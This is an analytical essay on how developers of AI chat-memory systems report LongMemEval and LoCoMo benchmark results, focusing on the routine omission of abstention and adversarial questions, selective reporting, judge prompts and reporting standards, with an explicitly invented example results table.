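Some researchers report abstention separately. *Drawing on Memory* (2026) uses 100 questions: 20 ordinary questions for each of four types, and 20 abstention questions adapted from all four. It scores each type only on its ordinary questions, so abstention does not affect those scores, and reports abstention as a fifth category. The paper describes this as the benchmark's own evaluation procedure.

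Others leave the abstention questions out of LongMemEval entirely, as developers do with LoCoMo. In a comparison of simple and complex memory systems, *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) notes that some published scores use only non-abstention questions, while its own full-set scores use all 500. The two scores can differ by several points. For example, a system that correctly answers 440 of the 470 ordinary questions but declines only ten of the 30 abstention questions scores 93.6% on the ordinary questions and 90.0% on the full set.

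### Retrieval scores that skip the questions

Developers often score a memory system's search step separately from its answers. One measure is recall at k, the share of the needed passages that appear in the first k results. If a question needs two passages and only one is in the first ten results, recall at 10 is 50%.

Calculating recall requires a list of the right passages, which an abstention question usually doesn't have. No session mentions the uncle's party, so recall would be zero divided by zero. Wu and colleagues therefore always skip the 30 abstention questions when they evaluate retrieval because, they say, these questions "generally refer to non-existing events". This rule is sensible for measuring search, but it means a recall figure for LongMemEval covers at most 470 questions and doesn't measure abstention.

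A retrieval score can include the adversarial questions and still not measure abstention. Hebb Mind's headline LoCoMo result is a recall at 10 of 95.75% over 1,978 questions. Only 1,540 LoCoMo questions lie outside category 5, so at least 438 of those scored must be adversarial. For these, the score shows whether the system found a session that the dataset lists as evidence. Because the test doesn't include generating an answer, it can't show whether the system would decline or accept the false premise.

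A system can easily retrieve the right memories and still answer wrongly. For the question about the Software Engineer Manager, Hindsight retrieved 65 memories, and the first three gave the user's title as Senior Software Engineer. A perfect recall score would be accurate for this search but wouldn't reflect the wrong answer that followed.

Whether a figure includes the abstention questions can also depend on whether it measures recall or accuracy. supermemory's report labels its headline 97% "Overall Recall@20 with aggregation", but gives the same 97%, with the same category scores, in a table of answers graded by a judge. The figure excludes the abstention questions if it is recall under Wu and colleagues' rule, but includes them if it is accuracy on all 500 questions.

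The 97% doesn't appear to be an ordinary accuracy score. It includes a 95% score on LongMemEval's 30 preference questions, but the nearest possible scores from one pass-or-fail run are 93.3% (28 right) and 96.7% (29 right). The 97% is also about 12 points higher than the scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, even though it is for GPT-4o, the oldest of the three answering models in the table. supermemory's report doesn't explain either oddity, so the 97% is not evidence of how often the system declines to answer.

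### The commercial assistants that never got the questions

The earliest LongMemEval results for commercial products also leave out abstention questions. In August 2024, before releasing the benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested the memory features of ChatGPT and Coze, a platform for building chat assistants. Both features worked only through a website, so human annotators entered each chat by hand. The test used 97 questions with short histories of three to six sessions.

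| System | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o mini | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| Coze | GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| Coze | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.7% |
| Whole history in the prompt | GPT-4o | 91.8% |

According to the paper's appendix, the team used an early version of the dataset, which had no abstention questions yet. The breakdown by ability therefore has columns for recalling facts, combining sessions, handling updates and reasoning about time, but none for abstention.

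These scores are too old to describe current products, but the gap in them matters because the test also showed how the assistants lost information. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually recorded a fact but often altered it when compressing its notes in later chats, while Coze often failed to record facts. An assistant with altered notes may accept a false premise because the notes no longer contradict it. One with missing notes may correctly decline to answer only because it never recorded the related event. The 97 questions couldn't distinguish these cases because all of them had answers in the chat history.

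## The reasons given for leaving the category out, and whether they hold

Developers who leave out LoCoMo's adversarial questions usually say that the questions have no answer key, that the result depends on the prompt rather than the memory system, or that earlier results left them out too. The natural objection to LongMemEval's abstention questions is that there are only 30. Each reason has some truth in it, but most justify grading the category carefully and reporting it separately rather than omitting it.

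### "There is no answer key"

*Mem0* excluded category 5 "because ground truth answers were unavailable", but adds in the same sentence that the system should recognise these questions as unanswerable, which is the correct response. A grader therefore only needs to know which questions are unanswerable, and LoCoMo's data file marks each of them with the number 5. Zep also calls the category unusable for lack of answers, and *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) ignored it for the same reason.

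The file also supplies a trap answer for each question, along with the label. The dataset notes for HiMGA, a memory system, reproduce a complete record, which contains the question "What did Caroline realize after her charity race?", a pointer to the relevant turn in the conversation, the category number and the trap answer, "self-care is important". According to *ATANT v1.1*, the same phrase is a correct answer in category 4, so the question's writer probably took an answerable question about the other speaker and swapped the names. A judge that receives the trap answer, labelled as a trap, can check whether the system gave that answer.

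The usual judge prompt does need replacing. The *HEAMS* prompt has a rule headed "ABSTENTIONS ARE WRONG", which makes sense for a question with an answer but would fail every correct response in category 5. *CoMem* (2026), a paper on reusing a language model's intermediate calculations, solves this by having GPT-4o judge categories 1 to 4 and a simple program judge category 5. The program passes a response if it is empty or matches a refusal rule. *ATANT v1.1* locates the empty-field fault in Mem0's evaluation code and gives a five-line patch for it.

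A better version of this objection is that nobody has checked the labels. In SQuAD 2.0, 7% of a sample of "unanswerable" questions had answers, and similar errors in LoCoMo would penalise systems for correct answers. The missing answer field also makes mistakes more likely. HiMGA's notes, for example, describe the trap answer as the one the conversation supports, and its software copies that answer into the answer field, which reverses the answer key.

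Developers don't hold the other categories to this standard, though. Penfield Labs found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers in categories 1 to 4, or 6.4%. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption says "a red sports car". That name appears only in an annotator's search terms, which no memory system receives. Another 24 answers attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. In its post, Zep complains of wrong speakers, ambiguous questions and missing image details, but still reports a score for those categories.

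### "It depends on the prompt, not on the memory system"

CortexDB's reason for leaving out category 5, the adversarial questions, is that scores on it aren't comparable across systems, a claim it attributes to the LoCoMo paper. Neither the paper's abstract nor its project page supports this. On the project page, Maharana et al. list adversarial questions among the five types they use to evaluate memory. One of their main findings is that models given long conversations hallucinate significantly, "leading to difficulty with adversarial questions". They evidently considered the category informative about differences between systems.

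CortexDB's page gets other details of the paper wrong too. It gives the average conversation length as 9,000 turns, but Maharana et al. originally reported 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. It also names the wrong conference.

Mem0's co-founder made a similar claim in a 2025 dispute with Zep. *ATANT v1.1* quotes him as writing that "the benchmark explicitly requires evaluation only on Categories 1–4", which the project page contradicts. He also insisted that the correct answers and the question total both come from those four categories. The dispute was about Zep's original score of 84%, so this supports the explanation that Zep had counted its correct category 5 answers without including that category's questions in the total.

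#### How much the prompt matters

The argument is stronger than its attribution. *Omni-SimpleMem* (2026), which describes how a memory system was improved automatically, reports results at each step for one LoCoMo conversation with 199 questions. When the system adopted the evaluator's refusal phrases, its category 5 score rose from 0.447 to 1.000. No other category gained more than 0.09 in that step, so most of the 55-point gain probably came from the change in wording.

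*The Sleeping Agent* adds that LoCoMo's phrase rule "rewards content removal". A system that has deleted most of a conversation will often find no information available and get credit for saying so. *CoMem*'s results partly fit this. Of the six methods tested, InfLLM and StreamingLLM have the highest category 5 scores (7.6% and 7.0%) but are among the three weakest on the other questions. However, MemoryLLM is the weakest on both.

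These are good objections to the phrase rule and to relying on an abstention rate alone. A judge can accept other wordings, and results on answerable questions show whether a system has lost its memories. Leaving category 5 out creates the opposite bias, in favour of guessing.

#### The reported categories depend on it too

Hebb Mind's developers graded the same responses to categories 1 to 4 with two judge prompts. Their own gave 73.8%, and Mem0's more lenient one gave 77.9%. Mem0's prompt accepts a response that gives one correct item from a list or a date up to 14 days off. The developers also credit much of Mem0's advertised 91.6% to its seven-step prompt for writing answers, although they didn't test that prompt. *MedMemoryBench* told models to keep their answers short because LoCoMo's official prompts produced unnecessarily long answers, which lower a score based on word overlap.

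Other parts of the system also affect scores. CortexDB scored 93.8% on LongMemEval with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the answers, but 88.4% with an open Llama model and a different reranker. CortexDB attributes its low open-domain score on LoCoMo partly to whether the language model draws on the conversation or on its own general knowledge. That isn't purely a matter of memory either, but CortexDB still reports the open-domain category.

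A fairer test gives every memory system the same prompt and checks whether their category 5 scores still differ. In *MemForest*'s test, MemoryOS had the highest category 5 score with all three language models, which would be unlikely if abstention depended only on the prompt.

CortexDB also makes an exception to its rule. Its LongMemEval score includes 30 abstention questions, which depend on the system's refusal behaviour just as LoCoMo's do. Yet it compares that score with Mem0's 93.4% and claims a lead, which amounts to two questions out of 500.

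*Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives two related reasons for leaving out category 5. The first is that most of the systems it uses for comparison "do not support this setting". But any system that writes answers can write that there is no answer, and if it never does, readers should know. The second is that the category mainly tests whether a system can detect unanswerable questions, not whether it can reconstruct memories. That is a reasonable argument for a paper about reconstruction, but a weaker one for a developer selling a memory system, since users will ask that system about things they never told it.

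### "Earlier results left it out"

The stated reason for excluding the category has changed as the practice has spread. In April 2025, *Mem0* cited missing answers. By November 2025, *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) excluded the category "following the prior research". In October 2026, *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) excluded it "following prior work", and *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) called the exclusion "the standard evaluation protocol". *LycheeMemory V2* describes the category as outside the "standard semantic-answering setting". These four explanations don't mention missing answers, so they give readers no claim to check.

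A paper can leave out category 5 because it copies an existing evaluation, without anyone deciding that abstention is unimportant. A new memory system needs scores from older ones for comparison, and copying an evaluation is the easiest way to get them. Both *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline* and *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* follow the evaluation set-up of Nemori, another memory system. Researchers who do this may never consider category 5 at all.

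Memori leaves the category out to keep scores comparable, which is a real benefit, since a score on 1,986 questions shouldn't be listed alongside scores on 1,540. But a developer can publish both totals at little extra cost. The system has already stored the ten conversations, so it only has to answer 446 more questions about them. CortexDB spent $29.27 on answering, judging and reranking for LongMemEval's 500 questions. At that rate, LoCoMo's category 5 would cost about $26, or less with the phrase rule, which needs no judge. EvalScope's public software already runs all 1,986 questions that way.

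Studies sometimes leave the category out even when the responses already exist. *The Sleeping Agent* excluded the adversarial questions from its main score, although the four compressed-memory methods in the study had answered them.

The larger disadvantage falls on whoever reports the full total first. *CoMem* gives an overall score of 38.3% on all five categories. Its figures imply 48.6% on categories 1 to 4, so a reader who compared the published total with other papers' scores would underrate the method by about ten points. Developers therefore have a reason to keep leaving the category out even if they have nothing to hide.

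### "Thirty questions are too few"

Small sample size is a reason to leave the category out only for LongMemEval, where a rate based on 30 questions is uncertain. It can't explain the omission from LoCoMo, because category 5 is the second largest of that benchmark's five categories.

Developers routinely report results on LongMemEval's preference questions, which test whether a system remembers what a user likes, even though there are only 30 of them, as many as there are abstention questions. CortexDB's developers report 28 of 30 correct, or 93.3%. The Wilson interval for that result is 79% to 98%, and it would be the same for 28 correct abstentions out of 30. They also set their development priorities by the results on LoCoMo's 96 open-domain questions, so they evidently consider a fairly small category informative.

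A developer could reply that the preference questions are all of one type, while the abstention questions come from four types. A single abstention rate averages over different tasks, but merging the abstention questions into those four types also mixes different abilities.

### Whether a weak result is the real reason

No developer says it left the category out because the score was low, but developers have a clear incentive to do so. Mem0's leaderboard (2026) lists self-reported LoCoMo scores between 92.2% and 96.1% for ZeroMemory, ByteRover, Zep and Mem0. Including category 5 lowers CortexDB's total by 5.7 points, which is more than the 3.9 points between the highest and lowest of those scores.

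The best evidence of selective reporting in AI, as opposed to an incentive for it, comes from a different kind of ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where users vote between responses from two anonymous models and the votes determine each model's score. It found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

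Choosing the best result inflates the score even if every version is equally good. Each measured score is partly luck, and the highest of several was probably lucky. If a company tests N versions,

E[ max(score₁, …, score_N) ] > E[ score_k ]

where E is the average over many repetitions and score_k is the score of any one version. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

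The typical size of the gain is less clear. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Singh and colleagues also couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they can't say how much Meta or Google gained. They acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. Still, the study shows that companies tested many versions in private, could choose which scores to publish, and could benefit from that choice.

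#### Studies of what developers disclose

Later studies mostly show how hard it would be for outsiders to notice selective reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected public results for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of 50,461 results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail that another team would need to reproduce them, and the gaps were widest in developers' own reports. But missing details don't show that anyone hid a bad score.

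*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, names selective testing and disclosure as a problem in developers' model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then compared recent reports with the standard and found that practice varied considerably. It suggests some innocent explanations, such as that developers may not have thought a detail important, or may have withheld example questions for security reasons or to keep them out of training data. *GardenBench* (2026) also says that developers often publish their evaluations selectively, but it relies on earlier studies for this claim.

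*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tested for one kind of selective reporting in 1,122 cases where AI replaced another scientific method. Researchers hiding unfavourable computing costs might report costs more often when the AI method performed better, but the study found no such pattern (p = 0.814). The test concerns costs rather than weak scores, so it can't rule out selective reporting in memory benchmarks, but it shows that figures can be missing for reasons unrelated to the result.

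#### What this means for category 5

CortexDB's use of the higher total as its headline is consistent with choosing a score because it is higher, but it also published the lower total and gave a reason for its preference. Developers who simply run software that skips category 5 may never have seen the score they leave out, unlike a company choosing among 27 scores.

Some reporting choices go against the developer's interest. Hebb Mind's developers recommend using their score without category 5, even though it is 3.2 points lower than their full total. *CoMem* reports 2.5% on category 5, when it could have followed the convention and left that figure out. *ATANT v1.1* also publishes a poor LoCoMo result, 42 of 476, but this hurts its developers less because the paper uses the result to argue that LoCoMo doesn't measure what the paper's own benchmark does. The same system scores 96% on that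 benchmark.

A developer who cared only about its ranking might even want category 5 included, because the phrase rule makes that category's score easy to inflate. If CortexDB had matched the expected wording and scored 446 of 446, its total would have been 89.9%, three points above its headline score.

A direct test would be to run all the systems on the category 5 questions with the same prompt and judge, then compare those whose developers omit the category with those whose developers report it. Clearly worse results in the first group would be evidence of selection, while about equal results would make habit the more likely explanation.

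## Publishing weak categories with the strong ones

Developers who leave out abstention, whether by habit or by choice, can fix this by printing the category in the same table as the headline score. Along with the percentage, readers need the counts behind it, the over-abstention rate, and enough detail about the judge and the runs to compare the result with other developers' results.

### A complete table and two summaries

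The results below are invented, as is Specimen, the memory system they describe. The test is LongMemEval, which has 500 questions. The 30 abstention questions have their own row, as in Graphonomous' table of results by ability, and the rows for the other four abilities contain only answerable questions.

| Ability | Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
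| Recalling facts | 150 | 144 | 4 | 2 | 96.0% | 92% to 98% |
| Combining sessions | 121 | 103 | 12 | 6 | 85.1% | 78% to 90% |
| Keeping up with changes | 72 | 67 | 4 | 1 | 93.1% | 85% to 97% |
| Reasoning about time | 127 | 109 | 13 | 5 | 85.8% | 79% to 91% |
| All answerable questions | 470 | 423 | 33 | 14 | 90.0% | 87% to 92% |
| Abstention | 30 | – | 5 | 25 | 83.3% | 66% to 93% |
| All questions | 500 | 423 | 38 | 39 | 89.6% | 87% to 92% |

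Specimen's developers would publish these notes under the table:

- The judge was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with LongMemEval's own instructions. A second judge looked for abstentions among the responses to answerable questions. Two people then read all 39 responses in the "Declined" column and the five failed abstentions.
- The developers ran the test three times with the same settings, having decided beforehand to tabulate the first run. The other runs scored 445 and 450 of 500, with 24 and 26 abstentions.
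- Of the 25 abstentions, 17 corrected the premise and eight only said that there was no record. Of the five failures, three accepted the false premise and two silently repaired the question.
- The totals leave out no questions.
- A public file contains the prompt for writing answers, the judges' instructions, and every question, response and verdict.

On LongMemEval, Specimen abstained on 14 of the 470 answerable questions, an over-abstention rate of 3.0%. Of its 39 abstentions, 25 (64%) were correct, but that share would fall to about 22% if only one question in 100 were unanswerable. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, Specimen would score 324 points on the answerable questions.

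A developer announcing this result in one line could write either of these sentences, each 19 words long:

- Misleading: "Specimen achieves 90% accuracy on LongMemEval, the standard 500-question benchmark of chat memory, and 96% on recalling individual facts."
- Fair: "Specimen answered 423 of LongMemEval's 470 answerable questions correctly, wrongly declined 14, and declined 25 of 30 unanswerable ones."

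The numbers in the misleading sentence are all correct, but the sentence would be equally true of a system that answered 448 of the 470 answerable questions and declined none of the other 30. It also picks out the best category, so a reader would probably assume the others are similar. The fair sentence is duller and leaves out the intervals, but it would be false of a system that never declines.

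### Every response, with a selective headline

Hindsight comes closest to publishing a file like Specimen's. Each LongMemEval question has its own page with the reference answer, the system's response and reasoning, the judge's explanation and the retrieved memories. The page for the question about the Software Engineer Manager, which the system failed, shows an accuracy of 0.00% and is as detailed as the page for the question about the uncle's party, which it passed.

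These pages let readers check the judge as well as the system. The judge's explanation for failing the response about the engineers contains an error. It describes the reference answer as calling the user's role "unclear", but according to the reference answer, the user mentioned one role and not the other. The verdict is still defensible, but readers could not have found the error from a total alone. Readers can also apply a different rule to silent repairs, or compare Hindsight with another system question by question.

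Hindsight groups the abstention questions under other abilities, so a reader who wants the abstention rate has to find the 30 question identifiers that end in "_abs" and count the passes.

Vectorize, the company behind Hindsight, is less careful in its advertising. Its product page gives a single LongMemEval figure, 94.6%, labeled "retrieval accuracy", and says the next best published system scored 74.0%. According to Boschi (2026), in *Agent Memory Benchmark*, the 94.6% measures whether the system answered correctly, not retrieval. Graphonomous lists three systems with higher scores, between 94.9% and 96.2%, though their developers used different models and methods.

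In a post introducing shared software for testing memory systems, Boschi argues that small changes to the judge's prompt, the answering prompt or the models can move accuracy by more than ten points, and says that Vectorize publishes all three. But the post's summary of what each dataset tests omits abstention, so a newcomer wouldn't know to look for it. The summary lists knowledge updates for LongMemEval, and multi-hop and temporal reasoning for LoCoMo.

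### A weak category under the wrong name

AutoMem has been unusually frank about its weakest category. In the post that corrected its scoring fault, it reported 6 of 13 on what it called multi-hop reasoning, described the result as bad and explained how it planned to improve. The post's headline score of 89.27% came from the same 233-question subset, although AutoMem wrote there that "the full run is the official number".

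AutoMem had changed its practice by May 2026. Its *Benchmarks for agent memory under pressure* (2026) leads with the full LoCoMo result, 1,683 of 1,986 (84.74%), and gives counts for all five categories. It names a dated version of the judge and publishes a digital fingerprint of the results file so that readers can detect later changes. It also warns readers not to treat the scores as a claim that AutoMem is the best system.

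The counts reveal something that AutoMem seems to have missed. The number of questions in each category shows that three of its labels belong to other LoCoMo categories:

| AutoMem's label | LoCoMo's category | March, two conversations | May, ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Multi-hop | 34 of 43 (79.1%) | 147 of 282 (52.1%) |
| Temporal | Temporal | 58 of 63 (92.1%) | 278 of 321 (86.6%) |
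| Multi-hop | Open-domain | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 45 of 96 (46.9%) |
| Open domain | Single-hop | 110 of 114 (96.5%) | 787 of 841 (93.6%) |
| Complex | Adversarial | Not in the subset | 426 of 446 (95.5%) |

The weakness AutoMem announced was therefore in open-domain questions, which need knowledge from outside the conversation. Its planned fixes were a second search that follows links between memories, longer chains of evidence and deeper searches for complex questions. These are sensible ways to improve multi-hop reasoning, but they may do little for open-domain questions. The real multi-hop questions, which AutoMem calls single-hop, account for 135 of the system's 303 failures in May, far more than any other category.

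The subset was also a poor guide, as its score on the real multi-hop questions was 27 points higher than the May run's. Changes to the system may explain part of the gap, since AutoMem's full-run score on the first four categories also fell, from 85.2% to 81.6%. The 13 open-domain questions gave almost the same rate as the later 96, but that was lucky, since the Wilson interval for 6 out of 13 is 23% to 71%.

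The May page still has two gaps. It lists LoCoMo's abstention questions under "complex", where a reader looking for them wouldn't recognise them. It also has no abstention row for LongMemEval, whose six rows add up to 435 of 500, although it does show a weak result on preferences, another category of 30 questions (17 of 30).

### Disclosure at the end of the page

CortexDB labels its LoCoMo headline "cats 1–4", so a careful reader can see that it doesn't cover every category. But the total including category 5, 81.2%, appears only in the list of threats to validity near the end. The headline table could have included that total in a second row, which would have taken no more space than the explanation for leaving it out.

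The same list includes other details that should be reported with the headline score. CortexDB ran LongMemEval six times and reported the median score, not the best. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.31 points, and switching the judge from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 changed them by about 0.6 points on average.

The 0.31 points cover only variation between runs. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.1 points at a score of 93.8%, so CortexDB's claimed lead of 0.4 points over Mem0 could easily be due to chance.

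### What reporting standards ask for

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that developers publish with a trained model. A model card gives results for separate groups of people, such as age groups, and for combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one of them. An average over all questions can hide a high error rate on abstention questions in the same way.

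Later standards cover how a test was run in more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state the number of questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It also asks for an example question with a response, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders or other automatic ones. Its summary checklist has no item for results by category, so a developer could meet every performance item and still publish only one average.

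Penfield Labs proposes a minimum list of details to report with memory benchmark scores: how the system takes in the conversations, the model it uses for searching, the answering prompt, the judge and its prompt, the number of runs, and the standard deviation across them. Reporting these would make scores much easier to compare, but the list omits which questions the score covers. Two developers could both comply while one counts 1,540 LoCoMo questions and the other 1,986.

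Government guidance from 2026 addresses that gap better. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). In the draft, NIST advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Hindsight's pages provide item-level results. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to also report how much each item's result varies between runs, since a system that always fails the same questions is easier to fix than one that fails different questions each time.

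*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has the clearest guidance on missing categories. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Under it, evaluators should state what a test covers, acknowledge "any excluded aspects", and measure the parts of an ability separately or in a way that doesn't confuse them with each other. CortexDB's LoCoMo page barely meets the requirement to acknowledge exclusions. LongMemEval tables that mix abstention questions into four other categories fail to keep abilities distinct.

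The network also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. LoCoMo's category 5 is an example, because developers who had no reference answers to match often dropped the questions instead of writing a new judge prompt. The guidance recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For an abstention category, that sample should include enough failed responses to show how often the judge wrongly passes them.

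*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says almost every evaluation should include a confidence interval, and gives the example of 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100. It also recommends that evaluators disclose the judge's version and prompt, how extensively people checked its verdicts, and any conflict of interest. The conflict-of-interest recommendation applies to Hindsight, AutoMem and CortexDB, whose published results all come from tests that the developers ran on their own systems.

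Developers can ignore this guidance, and public records suggest that most do. *Evaluation Cards* found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside party had reported results, the developers' reports included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, compared with 16.6% for the outside reports. The outside figure is also low, so outside testing doesn't guarantee good reporting.

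### Objections to full disclosure

One objection is that readers will make too much of small categories, as some developers already do. After scoring 29 of 30 on abstention, Graphonomous suggested training a classifier that could close "the last 3.3pp", which is one question. AutoMem drew up a three-part plan after a result on 13 questions.

If a developer hides the category, readers assume that the headline score also covers abstention. It is better to print "25 of 30" with its interval and avoid ranking systems on differences that could be due to chance. For a category as small as 13 questions, the developer could print only the count, since readers can see from "6 of 13" that the sample is small, while "46.15%" implies more precision than the test has.

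Developers also have reason to worry that rivals who publish less will use their disclosures against them. AutoMem's *Agent Memory in 2026* (2026), a comparison of seven memory systems, uses Mem0's published category scores to identify combining sessions as Mem0's weak spot. It names no weakness for Letta, a memory system with no published standard LoCoMo or LongMemEval score, and says that the missing score isn't a criticism of Letta's design.

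AutoMem's openness also makes it look worse. The post lists its LoCoMo score as 84.74% and Mem0's as 92.5%, and states that AutoMem isn't the top system. If Mem0's figure covers only the four categories that its public software runs, the matching figure for AutoMem is 81.6%, which is even further behind. A reader with only the two headline scores couldn't tell which comparison was fair.

A single developer can't remove this drawback, but comparison tables can reduce it by showing missing results as clearly as bad ones. AutoMem's benchmark page prints "not reported" or "not published" where a rival has no score. Doing the same in an abstention column would keep a system from looking strong merely because its developer left the cell blank. The EvalEval Coalition goes further in a guide to reading *Evaluation Cards*, telling readers that "the absence is your story" if a claim has no corresponding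 test.

The most serious objection is that a published category becomes a target for developers. Graphonomous' developers, for example, compare the abstention score they reached after changing their threshold to a rival's 30 of 30. Publication is meant to encourage some of this, because users benefit if a developer works on a weakness.

An over-abstention rate in the next row would show whether a system is cautious in general. It is harder to detect whether a system has been fitted to particular questions, because that requires questions the developer hasn't seen. ISED recommends keeping a large share of a test set private, because developers can use released questions to generate similar training data. That conflicts somewhat with publishing every response. LongMemEval's questions are already public, so Hindsight's pages give developers little they couldn't find elsewhere. For a private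 test, an evaluator could publish the counts, the judge's instruction and a few sample questions, and let a trusted outside party inspect the rest.

### Shared rules and outside tests

Benchmark maintainers could prevent much of the omission by changing their scoring programs. LongMemEval's identifiers already mark the abstention questions, so its program could report them in a separate row by default. LoCoMo's program could print the four-category and five-category totals side by side, and write "not run" if a developer skipped the fifth category. Developers would then have to remove a category deliberately, whereas many now leave it out by running someone else's program unchanged.

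A public leaderboard could enforce the same rule by rejecting any total score submitted without its category scores. *Evaluation Cards* offers a format that traces each score through a family of benchmarks, any larger index that includes it, the individual benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. For example, one path would be "LongMemEval, abstention questions, abstention rate" and another would be "LongMemEval, answerable questions, over-abstention rate". Readers could then see which path a headline score came from and which paths had no result.

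Competitors also need to trust whoever runs the shared software. Boschi invites anyone to connect a different memory system to Vectorize's program and run the same tests, which would remove differences in judges and prompts. But Vectorize chooses the datasets and default settings, and its own product appears in the results. An independent group could run the same program and decide in advance which categories count.

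Outside reruns would probably change some published scores. *Evaluation Cards* looked at 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported a result for the same model and measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but a reader with only one report wouldn't know that the score could vary this much.

An outside evaluator's main advantage in measuring abstention is the ability to write new questions and keep them secret. About 160 altered questions, each paired with its answerable original, would be enough to distinguish a system that declines 83% of the altered questions from one that declines 93%. The evaluator would use the same prompt and judge for every system and publish the abstention rate, the over-abstention rate and the pair score. It would still have to decide whether a silent repair counts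 as a failure, and should announce that rule before testing.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they couldn't have seen before, starting with models that process both images and text. Until someone does the same for chat memory, a buyer can ask a developer for its grades on the 30 LongMemEval questions whose identifiers end in "_abs". Any developer that has graded all 500 questions already has these grades.
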